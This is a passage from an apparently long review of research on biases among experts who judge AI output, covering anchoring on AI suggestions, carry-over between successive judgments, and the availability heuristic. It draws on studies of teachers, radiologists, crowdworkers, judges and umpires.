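| Suggested score of 5 | Stated source | Mean distance from the fair score | Share of the error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair score 8) | Colleague | 1.384 | 46% |
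| Too harsh (fair score 8) | AI | 1.584 | 53% |
| Too lenient (fair score 2) | Colleague | 1.930 | 64% |
| Too lenient (fair score 2) | AI | 1.813 | 60% |

The shares are approximate, because the distance ignores direction and a teacher who overshot the fair score would add to it.

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap for harsh scores by 22%, although the averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. The 22% figure comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between teachers and estimates the effect at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). By these two estimates, the label accounts for 7 to 10 percentage points of the original error. For lenient scores, the adjusted difference was −0.11 and not statistically significant. Its interval, from −0.63 to 0.41, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, but the label's effect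 did differ between the two scenarios in a test that combined them.

This experiment isolates the effect of the source better than the medical ones do. The teachers had the right answers in view and didn't need a suggested score, so sensible trust in a competent grader can't explain why they corrected the AI less. But every teacher saw a suggested score of 5, and without a comparison group that saw none, the experiment can't show how much the number itself influenced their scores. The teachers left half of the error uncorrected, which looks like strong anchoring, but some might have given the poor exercise a 3 or a 4 without any suggestion, as credit for effort.

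Goulas and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than the effect itself. They attribute 73% of the effect to the AI's perceived ability and 47% to its perceived responsibility, shares that must overlap because they total more than 100%. The teachers answered the questions about the grader only after giving their own score. They also rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because of its ability.

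Other experiments suggest that the label on the advice makes little difference. Sánchez describes one by Gaube and colleagues (2021), in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

Lay raters behaved much the same way. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowdworkers for a set of labelling experiments. In the main one, workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, choosing from 20 themes. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the workers' majority labels included 40% of those GPT-4 had picked for the same excerpts. Showing workers GPT-4's labels raised this to between 81% and 87%, depending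 on whether the screen listed them as "Suggested tags" or "Suggested tags from AI", or highlighted them in advance. Naming the AI therefore made a difference of at most six points, while showing the suggestions made a difference of more than 40. Some workers may have guessed that an AI was involved without being told, which would hide part of the effect of naming it.

If the label matters this little, much of what researchers call automation bias is a general tendency to be swayed by suggestions. Hiding that a draft score came from an AI would then do little to protect a review, and the reviewer would have to judge the work before seeing the score.

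### When reviewed labels become the answer key

Developers often test a model against labels that people have checked. If those people started from the model's own suggestions, the suggestions influence the labels used to score it. Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had reviewed GPT-4's suggestions. For Llama 3.1, an openly available model, the corresponding scores were 0.44 and 0.79.

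The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. Workers who saw no suggestions found four excerpts in which people based their vaccination decisions on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. This moved the theme from the least common motive of its kind to a tie for second most common.

All five workers endorsed 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and 38% when the labels were already highlighted. An evaluator who treats agreement as a sign of reliability could easily mistake the reviewed labels for better data, even though agreement rose because everyone saw the same suggestions. The workers who saw suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers. They took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those without suggestions, though they may have spent the extra time answering a question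 about how helpful the suggestions were.

Identifying these themes partly depends on interpretation, so nobody knows whether the reviewed labels were worse. GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes that the workers would otherwise have missed. Still, each model scored 0.79 against labels that its own suggestions had influenced, so neither score is independent evidence of quality. Domain experts might also depart from the suggestions more readily than crowdworkers did, but Schroeder and colleagues leave this question open.

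### When the number is not a suggested score

Some software gives experts a number about the work that isn't a proposed mark. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to grade the same Chinese-language course paper. It came with a report from an invented AI detector, which put the AI-written share of the text at either 7% or 87%. For half of the teachers, the researchers also highlighted four formulaic sentences in red and added wording that recommended checking them. The average marks out of 100 were as follows:

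| Detection rate | Without highlighting | With highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| 87% | 60.6 | 51.6 |

Teachers who saw 87 gave much lower marks than those who saw 7. Simple anchoring on the number would have had the opposite effect, so what the number meant outweighed any pull from its size. Red highlighting did not significantly change the marks when the rate was 7%, but it lowered them by another nine points when the rate was 87%. A plausible explanation is that the high rate made teachers suspicious and the highlighting gave them specific sentences to suspect.

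A teacher who believes that an AI wrote a paper has a reason to mark down its originality, but the teachers who saw the high rate also rated the language and logic lower, although the words were identical. Without highlighting, the average rating on a seven-point scale fell from 5.7 to 4.1 for language and from 4.5 to 3.5 for logical structure. The separate ratings rose and fell together so closely that the teachers seem to have formed one overall impression and based every rating on it.

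Without highlighting, the marks given at the two detection rates differed by a Cohen's d of about 2.5, which is very large for this literature. This is partly because marks within each group varied little, with a standard deviation of about 5. The two rates, 7% and 87%, were also very far apart, there was only one paper, and just 16 of the teachers had ever used a detector or similar tool. No group read an equally strong suspicion from a human colleague, so the experiment can't show that the teachers gave the report special weight because it came from a machine.

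### A trial that found no trace in physicians' notes

In most of these experiments, the researchers had planted errors or invented the AI, and the answers had no real consequences. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a working system with real patients in two Chinese hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot called PreA. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report before they met the patient.

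If physicians had copied from the chatbot, their notes on its patients should have differed from their other notes. Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell the two sets apart, and it did little better than chance (F1 = 0.57, P = 0.81). They also found no significant differences in any of the five parts of the notes, including the diagnosis and the tests ordered. They regard this as compelling evidence that the physicians did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote.

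The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is weaker evidence against anchoring, because the classifier compared two collections of notes rather than what a physician would have written about the same patient with and without the report. A physician who wrongly accepted a suggestion of asthma would write a note that looks like any other note about asthma. The classifier could detect this influence only if the chatbot's suggestions differed systematically from the physicians' usual diagnoses.

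The physicians' notes substantially agreed with the chatbot's diagnosis in 66.7% of cases. They disagreed outright in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on which part of the notes the researchers compared, and the remaining notes were blank. High agreement could mean that the chatbot was right, that the physicians followed it, or both. Researchers could test this by having the chatbot write a report on every patient, showing physicians only half of the reports, and checking whether agreement is higher for the reports they saw. The physicians' feedback suggests that the chatbot influenced them at least somewhat. Of the 111 physicians, 72 rated it useful or very useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features.

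Anchoring is also likely to be weaker in a clinic than in an experiment. The specialists read the report quickly and then examined and questioned the patient, which gave them plenty of evidence of their own. Radiologists who judge a single image beside a suggested category have much less evidence to weigh against the suggestion.

Experts sometimes make too little use of an AI's answer. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians who anchored strongly on the model's answers should have come closer to its score. But they had to question the model themselves, so many may have formed a diagnosis before they saw its answer, and could have anchored on their own first impression instead. The trial did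 not test this explanation or alternatives such as poor prompting.

### Whether experience protects

In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow suggestions that were too high. But the most experienced group had only five radiologists, and the experiment had no unaided baseline, so their advantage might reflect better reading of difficult mammograms as much as resistance to the AI.

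In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI system, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). The three beginners were certain that there was no aneurysm in these places in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI, but in only 7 when they could see its marks. The figure for the three board-certified radiologists fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and for the three specialists in neuroradiology it was 19 both times. The beginners also gained the most from the AI, with the share of real aneurysms they found rising from 69% to 100%.

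With three people in each group, one unusually stubborn or trusting radiologist could change the picture. The eardrum experiment is larger, and whether experience protected its participants depends on how one counts. These are the results for the three images with wrong suggestions:

| Clinical experience | Correct without AI | Correct with the wrong suggestion | Fall in points | Fall as a share of correct answers |
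|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 | 51% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 | 40% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 | 36% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 | 36% |

The most experienced physicians lost the most points, but they also started with the most correct answers. They lost about a third of their correct answers, and the students lost half of theirs. Physicians with 11 or more years of experience did not lose a smaller share than those with 6 to 10. For a hospital estimating how many extra mistakes a faulty AI would cause, the relevant measure is points lost, which experience did not reduce.

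Other results on experience are mixed. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study from 2023, found no significant difference in errors between radiologists with more and less experience of mammography. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers with an AI that was right about only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy in both groups, but not when the AI was wrong, and not among students when the X-rays showed an abnormality. In the Greek experiment, the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years of teaching. It appeared larger among teachers who were younger than 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but some of these comparisons are too imprecise to rely on.

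Expertise may protect people's judgment of the work better than it protects their decisions about it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents graded breast images and chose what to do next while seeing an AI's risk estimates, some of which were wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where they graded the image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. They combined a wrong grade with the right management in 4.3% of evaluations. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up on an AI's finding for legal reasons, even if they personally doubted it. If reviewers of AI output feel the same pressure, their approvals and rejections will follow the AI more closely than their opinions do, and an organisation that records only the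 final decision will not see that they disagreed.

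## How earlier outputs affect the judgment of the next one

The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study each scored 360 AI responses, so they judged nearly every response straight after another one. Carry-over, the influence of earlier outputs on the judgment of the present one, can take three forms. Assimilation pulls a score towards the previous one, so an average answer looks better after an excellent one. Contrast pushes the score away from the previous one, so the same answer looks worse. A lasting first impression affects all later scores, as when an expert who reads three bad answers first marks the next fifty more harshly.

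In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), participants saw explanations of how much each word of a text had influenced an AI's verdict, then rated the importance of one word. Their ratings moved towards the importance of the preceding word (assimilation) when the two words formed a common phrase, and away from it (contrast) when they did not. The paper suggests that people assimilate when they take in the whole and contrast when they look at details. If so, ratings of successive replies in one conversation might move towards each other, while ratings of answers to unrelated questions might move apart, but participants in this study did not judge whole outputs.

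Some influence from earlier outputs is reasonable learning. An expert who has never seen a model's work needs a few examples to learn what a typical answer looks like, and one who finds errors in three answers has good reason to check the fourth more carefully. The influence is a bias when it changes the score of an output that the expert could judge without knowing what came before.

### Measuring carry-over

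Researchers can measure carry-over from one output to the next with a regression:

S_t = α + βQ_t + γS_{t−1} + ε_t

Here S_t is the score an expert gives to output number t, Q_t is the quality of that output, S_{t−1} is the expert's previous score, and ε_t is everything else that affects the score. If γ is 0, the previous score has no effect on the present one when quality is held constant. If γ is 0.2, every 10 extra points on the previous output add 2 points to the present score, an effect called assimilation. If γ is −0.2, they subtract 2 points, which is called contrast.

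Suppose an expert scores six outputs from 0 to 100 and regards 60 as average. The expert gives the first output the score it deserves. After that, each score equals the output's quality plus γ times the amount by which the previous score exceeded 60. The table shows the results when the outputs arrive in sorted order (A, B, C, D, E, F) and in a mixed order (A, D, B, E, C, F):

| Output | Quality | Contrast (γ = −0.2), sorted | Contrast, mixed | Assimilation (γ = 0.2), sorted | Assimilation, mixed |
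|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 80 | 74 | 81 | 86 | 81 |
| C | 60 | 57 | 65 | 65 | 57 |
| D | 60 | 61 | 54 | 61 | 66 |
| E | 40 | 40 | 36 | 40 | 44 |
| F | 30 | 34 | 29 | 26 | 29 |

C and D are equally good, but with contrast their scores depend on the order. In the sorted order, D scores 61 and C scores 57. In the mixed order, D follows the best output and scores 54, while C follows a poor one and scores 65. The average of all six scores stays within 1.5 points of 60 in every column, so someone who looked only at the average would hardly notice these shifts.

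The two orders also show why the order must be random. Suppose another expert has no carry-over and gives every output the score it deserves. A researcher who cannot measure quality might leave out Q_t and regress each score on the previous one. In the sorted order, the slope is 0.91 because good outputs follow good outputs, so the expert seems to assimilate strongly. In the mixed order, the slope is −0.14, so the expert seems to show contrast. Including a measure of quality helps only to the extent that the measure is accurate, because γ can absorb any differences in quality that the measure misses.

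Random order removes all but a small part of the link between the quality of one output and the next. When an expert works through a fixed set of six, the outputs that remain after a good one are slightly worse on average. This alone produces an average slope of −0.2 if the regression doesn't control for quality. With a set of 100, the slope is only about −0.01.

Differences in strictness between experts can also look like assimilation when researchers pool their data, because a generous expert gives high scores after high scores. Giving each expert a separate α removes this problem but makes γ come out too low when each expert judges only a few outputs. This happens because if one score is above the expert's own average, the others must on average be below it.

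The regression can also miss a lasting first impression. If a terrible first output lowers all of an expert's later scores by five points, the expert looks strict. To detect the effect, researchers need to randomize which outputs experts see first and compare their scores for the same later outputs.

### Judges, loan officers and umpires

The best field evidence of carry-over comes from experts judging something other than AI output. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, used a yes-or-no version of the regression to study asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. In all three groups, a favourable decision made another favourable decision less likely:

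| Experts | Decisions included | Fall after a favourable decision, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges | All | 0.5 |
| Asylum judges | Same day, same type of case, no extreme judges | 3.3 |
| Loan officers, paid for every approval | All | 8 |
| Loan officers, paid for every approval | Officers with moderate approval rates | 23 |
| Umpires | All called pitches | 0.9 |
| Umpires | Pitches directly after another called pitch | 1.5 |

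The asylum data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 American judges. Immigration courts assign cases to their judges at random, and each judge normally hears them in order of arrival. A war can bring many similar applicants at once, so the order isn't strictly random. But that would make successive decisions more alike, and Chen and colleagues found the opposite. They estimate that the 3.3-point effect reversed about 1.6% of the decisions in that group. They can't tell which decisions were wrong, because no one knows the correct decision in each case.

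Researchers did have an answer key for the loan officers' decisions. Indian bankers with an average of ten years' experience reviewed real applications that banks had already processed, six per session. Chicago Booth's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?*, a summary of the research, reports that there were 188 bankers. The order within each session was random, and the officers knew that their decisions would not affect any loans. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, which creates the small negative remainder described above. This fixed mix can't explain much of the 8-point effect, because officers approved 78% of good loans and 62% of bad ones, and at those rates it would produce a difference of only about 0.6 points. The effect also stayed much the same when Chen and colleagues controlled for the true quality of each loan.

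The umpires provide the most precise test. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire should call the pitch a strike if it passed through a defined zone, and a ball if it didn't. Cameras recorded the location of about 1.5 million such pitches. Chen and colleagues compared pitches in the same location, so the influence of the previous call was an error. Pitchers were slightly more likely to throw a true strike after a called strike, which would have made consecutive strike calls more common, the opposite of what the study found.

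Chen and colleagues favor the gambler's fallacy as the explanation, the belief that streaks are unlikely to occur by chance. A judge who has just granted asylum expects the next case to be weaker before opening the file, and this expectation influences the decision when the evidence is unclear. Contrast also produces a negative γ, but in that case the judge finds the next file weak only after reading it and comparing it with the last one.

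One of their tests favours the gambler's fallacy over contrast as the explanation. If contrast were responsible, an outstanding previous case should affect the next decision more than one that barely succeeded. Among judges and loan officers, the quality of the previous case made no difference after the researchers accounted for whether it had succeeded. But they measured quality imperfectly, so they could not rule out contrast.

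There was less evidence that experts were trying to meet a quota. With a quota, only the number of recent approvals should matter, but the most recent decision mattered more than the one before it. Umpires also did not seem to be making up for doubtful calls, since the effect was at least as strong after obviously correct calls.

Contrast could affect any score an expert gives to AI output, while the gambler's fallacy should mainly affect experts who expect a certain mix of good and bad work. A reviewer who believes that a third of an agent's code changes are faulty may start looking for a fault after approving three in a row. The researchers gave the loan officers a similar expectation by telling them that about two-thirds of the loans were good.

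In other fields, earlier items don't shift later judgments in a consistent direction. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) cites studies that found both assimilation and contrast in sports competitions and in the *Idol* singing contests. In hiring, assessors who had graded earlier candidates generously graded the next one more harshly to compensate. The paper also describes a tendency for items late in a sequence to be ranked better. This position effect could occur even if the preceding item had no influence.

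### First impressions of an AI

An early experiment on AI output tested the effect of a constant reference rather than carry-over from earlier outputs. Santhanam and colleagues asked 77 crowdworkers to rate replies from three chatbots, which were much weaker than current ones. When the screen showed two questions at a time, the mean rating was 72.9 among workers who saw a human reply marked 100 and 58.9 among those who saw no reference. When it showed one question at a time, the means were 69.0 and 61.3.

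Contrast with a good human reply should have lowered the chatbot's ratings. The results therefore look more like assimilation, though workers may just have learned the rating scale from the human reply. That reply also stayed on the screen throughout, so the experiment can't show whether one chatbot reply affected the rating of the next.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested first impressions directly, again with lay raters. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions, each shown with the company report table from which an AI had supposedly extracted it. In fact, the researchers had chosen the figures. The first three were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then judged the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

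The opening figures made no meaningful difference to those seven judgments. Workers in both groups were about equally accurate, caught a similar share of the errors and rejected a similar share of the correct figures. Workers who had started with three errors rejected slightly more correct figures, but Beck and colleagues think this may be due to chance. Leaving out workers who gave the same answer to all ten tables didn't change the result.

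This null result is fairly firm for Beck and colleagues' task. The study was large enough to detect a two-point difference in accuracy from another change to the task, so it would probably have detected a clearly larger effect of first impressions. But the two groups may not have formed different impressions of the AI. Beck and colleagues describe no feedback after each answer, and a worker who overlooked the opening errors would have had no reason to distrust the AI. Workers caught about 80% of the errors in which the figure was misspelled or came from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the rules. Both groups had also seen one correct and one incorrect example before starting, which may have taught them to expect a mixture.

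Beck and colleagues cite contrary evidence from an experiment in which users who saw an AI system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors (Nourani et al., 2021). A clear failure may also make people check the next outputs more carefully for a while, an effect that could be lost in an average over seven judgments.

The experiment did not test whether each figure affected the judgment of the next one. The last seven tables appeared in random order, but the software did not record that order, so Beck and colleagues could not estimate γ. A task with ten tables is also too short to show whether people gradually stop checking an AI that keeps getting things right.

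### Effort, bonuses and attitudes

Beck and colleagues also varied what workers had to do when they rejected one of the AI's figures. Half had to enter the correct figure, while the others only had to mark the AI's figure as wrong. Workers who had to enter a correction rejected fewer of the AI's figures, both wrong and correct.

In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have made workers want more evidence before they objected. Their overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68% when they had to enter a correction and 66% when they did not, and the difference disappeared in a regression that adjusted for other factors. This complicates the paper's warning that requiring corrections degrades human review. Whether the workers' added caution does harm depends on whether a missed error is worse than a needless objection. Where it is, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group look for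 errors and another correct them.

They also offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but this had no meaningful effect. The bonus was small and most workers could expect not to get it, so the result is weak evidence about stronger incentives. The task may also have been too hard for extra motivation to help, since accuracy was only 21% on one table that required specialist knowledge.

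Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Workers who had expressed more scepticism in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. Only 1,230 of the workers had taken the survey. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their greater accuracy.

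### Reports and order effects in labelling

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators rated how subjective texts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The texts were articles and web pages, not AI output. Two annotators rated 250 of the texts again four months later, and one of them suggested in an interview that carry-over from the surrounding texts might explain some of the changes. After several subjective texts in a row, this annotator may have started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next text as more objective than they otherwise would have.

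This sounds like contrast, but looking for a change after a streak would also fit the gambler's fallacy. One person's recollection can't show which it was, or how large the effect was. The correlations between an annotator's first and second ratings of the 250 texts were only 0.58 and 0.42. Order could have contributed substantially to the differences, but so could many other causes, especially as the annotators had originally disagreed sharply on most of these texts.

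Beck and colleagues cite their own 2024 paper as showing that the order of items changes the labels people give them.

Carry-over can also occur between questions about the same output. *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?* (2026), a study of consumer ratings, cites Shimada and Katahira (2023), who found assimilation between successive answers on rating scales, meaning that each answer is pulled towards the one before. They concluded that this lowers the true reliability and validity of groups of related questions. If experts rate correctness, then empathy, then safety, a high mark for correctness may raise the next two. The three marks would then agree closely but would not be independent evidence. The same paper cites an experiment by Mehr and Simmons (2024) in which rating a product's individual features first changed people's overall rating of it.

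### Reviewers and their own first scores

An expert's first impression of a single piece of work might also persist after new evidence shows it was wrong. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested whether reviewers anchor on their own earlier scores. The participants were 108 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students, who reviewed an invented paper about a tool for flagging untrustworthy products. They were experts, though many worked outside the paper's subfield, and they were not judging AI output.

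The paper's main result appeared in an animated graph. Half of the reviewers saw the working graph, which showed an improvement of 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The other half saw only the first frame, which showed an improvement of 0.02. After these reviewers had submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their reviews. Because the authors hadn't caused the fault, reviewers had no reason to keep marking the paper down for it. If they anchored on their first scores, their revised scores should have stayed below those of reviewers who saw the working graph from the start.

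| Score | Initial mean, frozen graph | Revised mean | Mean with working graph from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

"Evaluation" measures how well the paper's evidence supports its conclusions, so the graph should affect it most. Neither revised mean differed significantly from the mean of the reviewers who saw the working graph from the start. Liu and colleagues reported no evidence of anchoring.

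The overall scores provide only weak support for this conclusion. Liu and colleagues chose a sample size that they expected would detect a difference of 0.25 points, but the scores varied more than they had assumed. With 54 reviewers in each group and the observed variances (2.53 and 2.00), the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in means of about 0.7 points. The frozen graph lowered the mean overall score by only 0.52 points. So even if every reviewer had refused to change the overall score, the study would have had little more than an even chance of detecting the effect.

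The evaluation scores are more informative. Liu and colleagues measured differences with the Vargha-Delaney A, the probability that a random reviewer from the working-graph group gave a higher score than a random reviewer from the other group, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. For evaluation scores, A was 0.64 before the revision and 0.49 after it (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.59). The interval excludes the original gap, so reviewers didn't stick to their first scores, but a gap about two-thirds as large could remain. Liu and colleagues also hadn't preregistered an analysis of the evaluation scores.

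Anchoring may be stronger among unsure reviewers. The confident reviewers, 41 in each group, had a mean overall score of 6.00 in both groups. Among the unconfident reviewers, 13 in each group, the mean was 5.62 after revision, compared with 6.15 for those who had seen the working graph from the start. With so few reviewers, that difference could easily be due to chance. The reviewers revised their scores without colleagues watching. At a real conference, a reviewer may defend a first score to avoid looking careless, which would keep scores from changing even without anchoring.

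### When carry-over is likely

In the field data, carry-over was strongest when the evidence about the current case was weak. Among umpires, it was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone than for obvious ones. It was smaller among loan officers who spent longer on a file, and among more experienced judges and loan officers. A simple explanation is that people combine what they expect with what they see, and rely more on their expectations when what they see is unclear.

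The previous case also had more influence when it was recent and similar. Among asylum judges, the effect was about three times as large when both applicants had the same nationality. It was also larger after two grants in a row, when judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum than after two denials. Stronger incentives for accuracy nearly eliminated the effect among loan officers as a whole, but officers with moderate approval rates were still 5 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the previous one.

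Experts who judge AI output often work under the conditions that strengthened the effect of one judgment on the next. They may approve or reject dozens of similar answers in one sitting, many of them borderline, with little stake in any one verdict. Carry-over is less likely when an expert spends an hour on each deliverable and checks it against a detailed rubric. For borderline answers judged in quick succession, the field evidence is consistent with a shift of a few percentage points. The direction is harder to predict, because the decisions of judges, loan officers and umpires moved away from the previous one, while successive answers on rating scales tend to move towards it.

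The null results don't rule out such a shift. Beck and colleagues tested whether three opening outputs had a lasting effect on lay raters, and Liu and colleagues tested whether experts stuck to their first opinion of the same paper. Neither study estimated γ for experts judging one AI output after another. An organisation that already collects expert scores could estimate γ with little extra work by randomising the order of the outputs for each expert and recording that order with the scores.

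## Availability: how memorable successes and failures colour the next judgment

A memorable output can affect an expert's verdict weeks later, whereas carry-over comes from outputs the expert has just judged. A lawyer who once caught a chatbot inventing a court case may think of it whenever that chatbot cites anything. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced the concept of availability, the habit of judging frequency by ease of recall. This usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency, such as fame or shock, makes examples easy to recall.

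In one of their studies, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists contained 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others reversed the sexes. Of the 99 people asked which sex appeared more often, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Other listeners, asked to write down the names they remembered, recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

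### Ease of recall and number of examples

The famous names came to mind more easily, but the listeners also remembered more of them, so they might have judged by the feeling of ease or by the number of names they recalled. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated the two by making people recall so many examples that the task became hard. They asked 40 students to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or 6 or 12 on which they had not. The students then rated their own assertiveness from 1 to 10.

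Students who recalled 6 assertive acts gave themselves an average of 6.3, while those who recalled 12 gave themselves 5.2. The second group had more evidence of being assertive but rated themselves lower, presumably because they had struggled to find it. The pattern reversed for unassertive acts, with averages of 5.2 after 6 examples and 6.2 after 12. This first result narrowly missed statistical significance, but a second experiment with 158 students found the same pattern. In a third, described by Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998), some students could blame their difficulty on distracting music. They judged by the number of examples instead, and rated themselves as more assertive after recalling 12 than after recalling 6.

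Later evidence for the feeling of ease is mixed. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) meta-analysed published and unpublished experiments of this type. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) puts their estimate at a d of about 0.4 after correction for publication bias. It also describes a project that repeated 12 experiments in a large, nationally representative sample. All but the assertiveness experiment replicated.

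The difference matters when experts are asked to list a model's faults before rating it. If ratings depend on how easily faults come to mind, asking for two faults could lower the rating more than asking for ten, because two are easy to find. If ratings depend on the number of faults listed, asking for ten would lower the rating more. The evidence is too weak to say which to expect.

### How 2% becomes 30%

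Suppose a model fails on 4 of 200 outputs, or 2%. A month later, the expert who reviewed them can recall only ten, and three of those are failures. If the expert estimates the failure rate from memory, the estimate will be 30%, which is 15 times the true rate.

Every one of those memories is accurate. The problem is that the expert remembers three of the four failures (75%) but only 7 of the 196 successes (3.6%). If p is the true failure rate, and r_F and r_S are the chances of remembering a failure and a success, then

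share of failures among remembered outputs = p·r_F / [p·r_F + (1 − p)·r_S]

With the same two chances of remembering, other failure rates give these results:

| True failure rate | Share of failures among remembered outputs | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.5% | 17.5 times |
| 2% | 30% | 15 times |
| 10% | 70% | 7 times |
| 20% | 84% | 4.2 times |

Evaluators overestimate the failure rate by the largest proportion when failures are rare, so memory becomes a worse guide as models improve. Memorable successes lead them to overrate the model instead. If four of 200 outputs were brilliant and the rest adequate, the same arithmetic would make brilliant outputs seem 15 times as common as they were.

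Experts can also underestimate how often a model fails because they don't notice some of its errors. A reviewer who approves faulty code remembers it as a success. Someone who catches 40% of a model's errors will estimate its failure rate at less than half the true value, even if they remember every output perfectly. Availability can therefore bias judgment in either direction, making a model seem worse than it is when its errors are obvious and better when they are easy to miss.

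A wrong estimate of the failure rate matters most when an expert has to say whether a model is reliable enough to use. It can also change the verdict on a single output, because a reviewer who expects more failures should need less evidence to reject something. In signal detection theory, if a missed flaw and a needless objection are equally costly, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is now the failure rate the reviewer believes in. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who judges 200 new outputs, of which four are flawed:

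| Believed failure rate | Best criterion for that belief | Flaws caught, out of 4 | Sound outputs rejected, out of 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (correct) | 1.95 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 30% (from memory) | 0.42 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The reviewer with the inflated estimate catches four times as many flaws but also rejects about 15 sound outputs. A safety team might accept that tradeoff, but a team that considers missed flaws especially harmful can lower its criterion for rejecting outputs for that reason, without overestimating how often the model fails.

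### Physicians after a memorable diagnosis

The largest field study of availability among experts is about testing for a disease, not evaluating AI output. *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) used records of 416,720 visits by patients who were short of breath, covering 7,370 physicians at 104 American hospitals for military veterans. A pulmonary embolism, which is a blockage in an artery of the lung, usually by a clot, can cause shortness of breath. Physicians can look for one with a blood test or a scan, and they ordered at least one of these tests in 9.0% of the visits.

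Ly compared each physician's testing before and after they diagnosed an embolism. In the ten days after the diagnosis, physicians tested 1.4 percentage points more of their patients than in the ten days before (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.34), an increase of about 15% over the usual rate. The comparison adjusted for differences between physicians and for patients' recorded risk factors, such as cancer, recent surgery and a fast pulse.

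Several checks support the view that the diagnosis itself caused the increase. Later patients were no older or sicker on the available measures. Physicians did not significantly increase embolism testing after diagnosing a collapsed lung, and diagnosing an embolism did not lead them to order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays. Fear of lawsuits is also a weaker explanation here than elsewhere, because patients cannot sue these physicians for malpractice in civil court.

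Ly found no significant increase in any later ten-day period and concludes that the effect did not persist. But as Ly acknowledges, none of the later confidence intervals excluded an increase of 1.4 points. Testing was also 0.87 points higher over the 60 days after the diagnosis than over the 60 days before. An increase that lasted only ten days would have raised the 60-day average by only about 0.2 points, so some of the effect probably lasted longer, unless the ten days just before the diagnosis were unusual.

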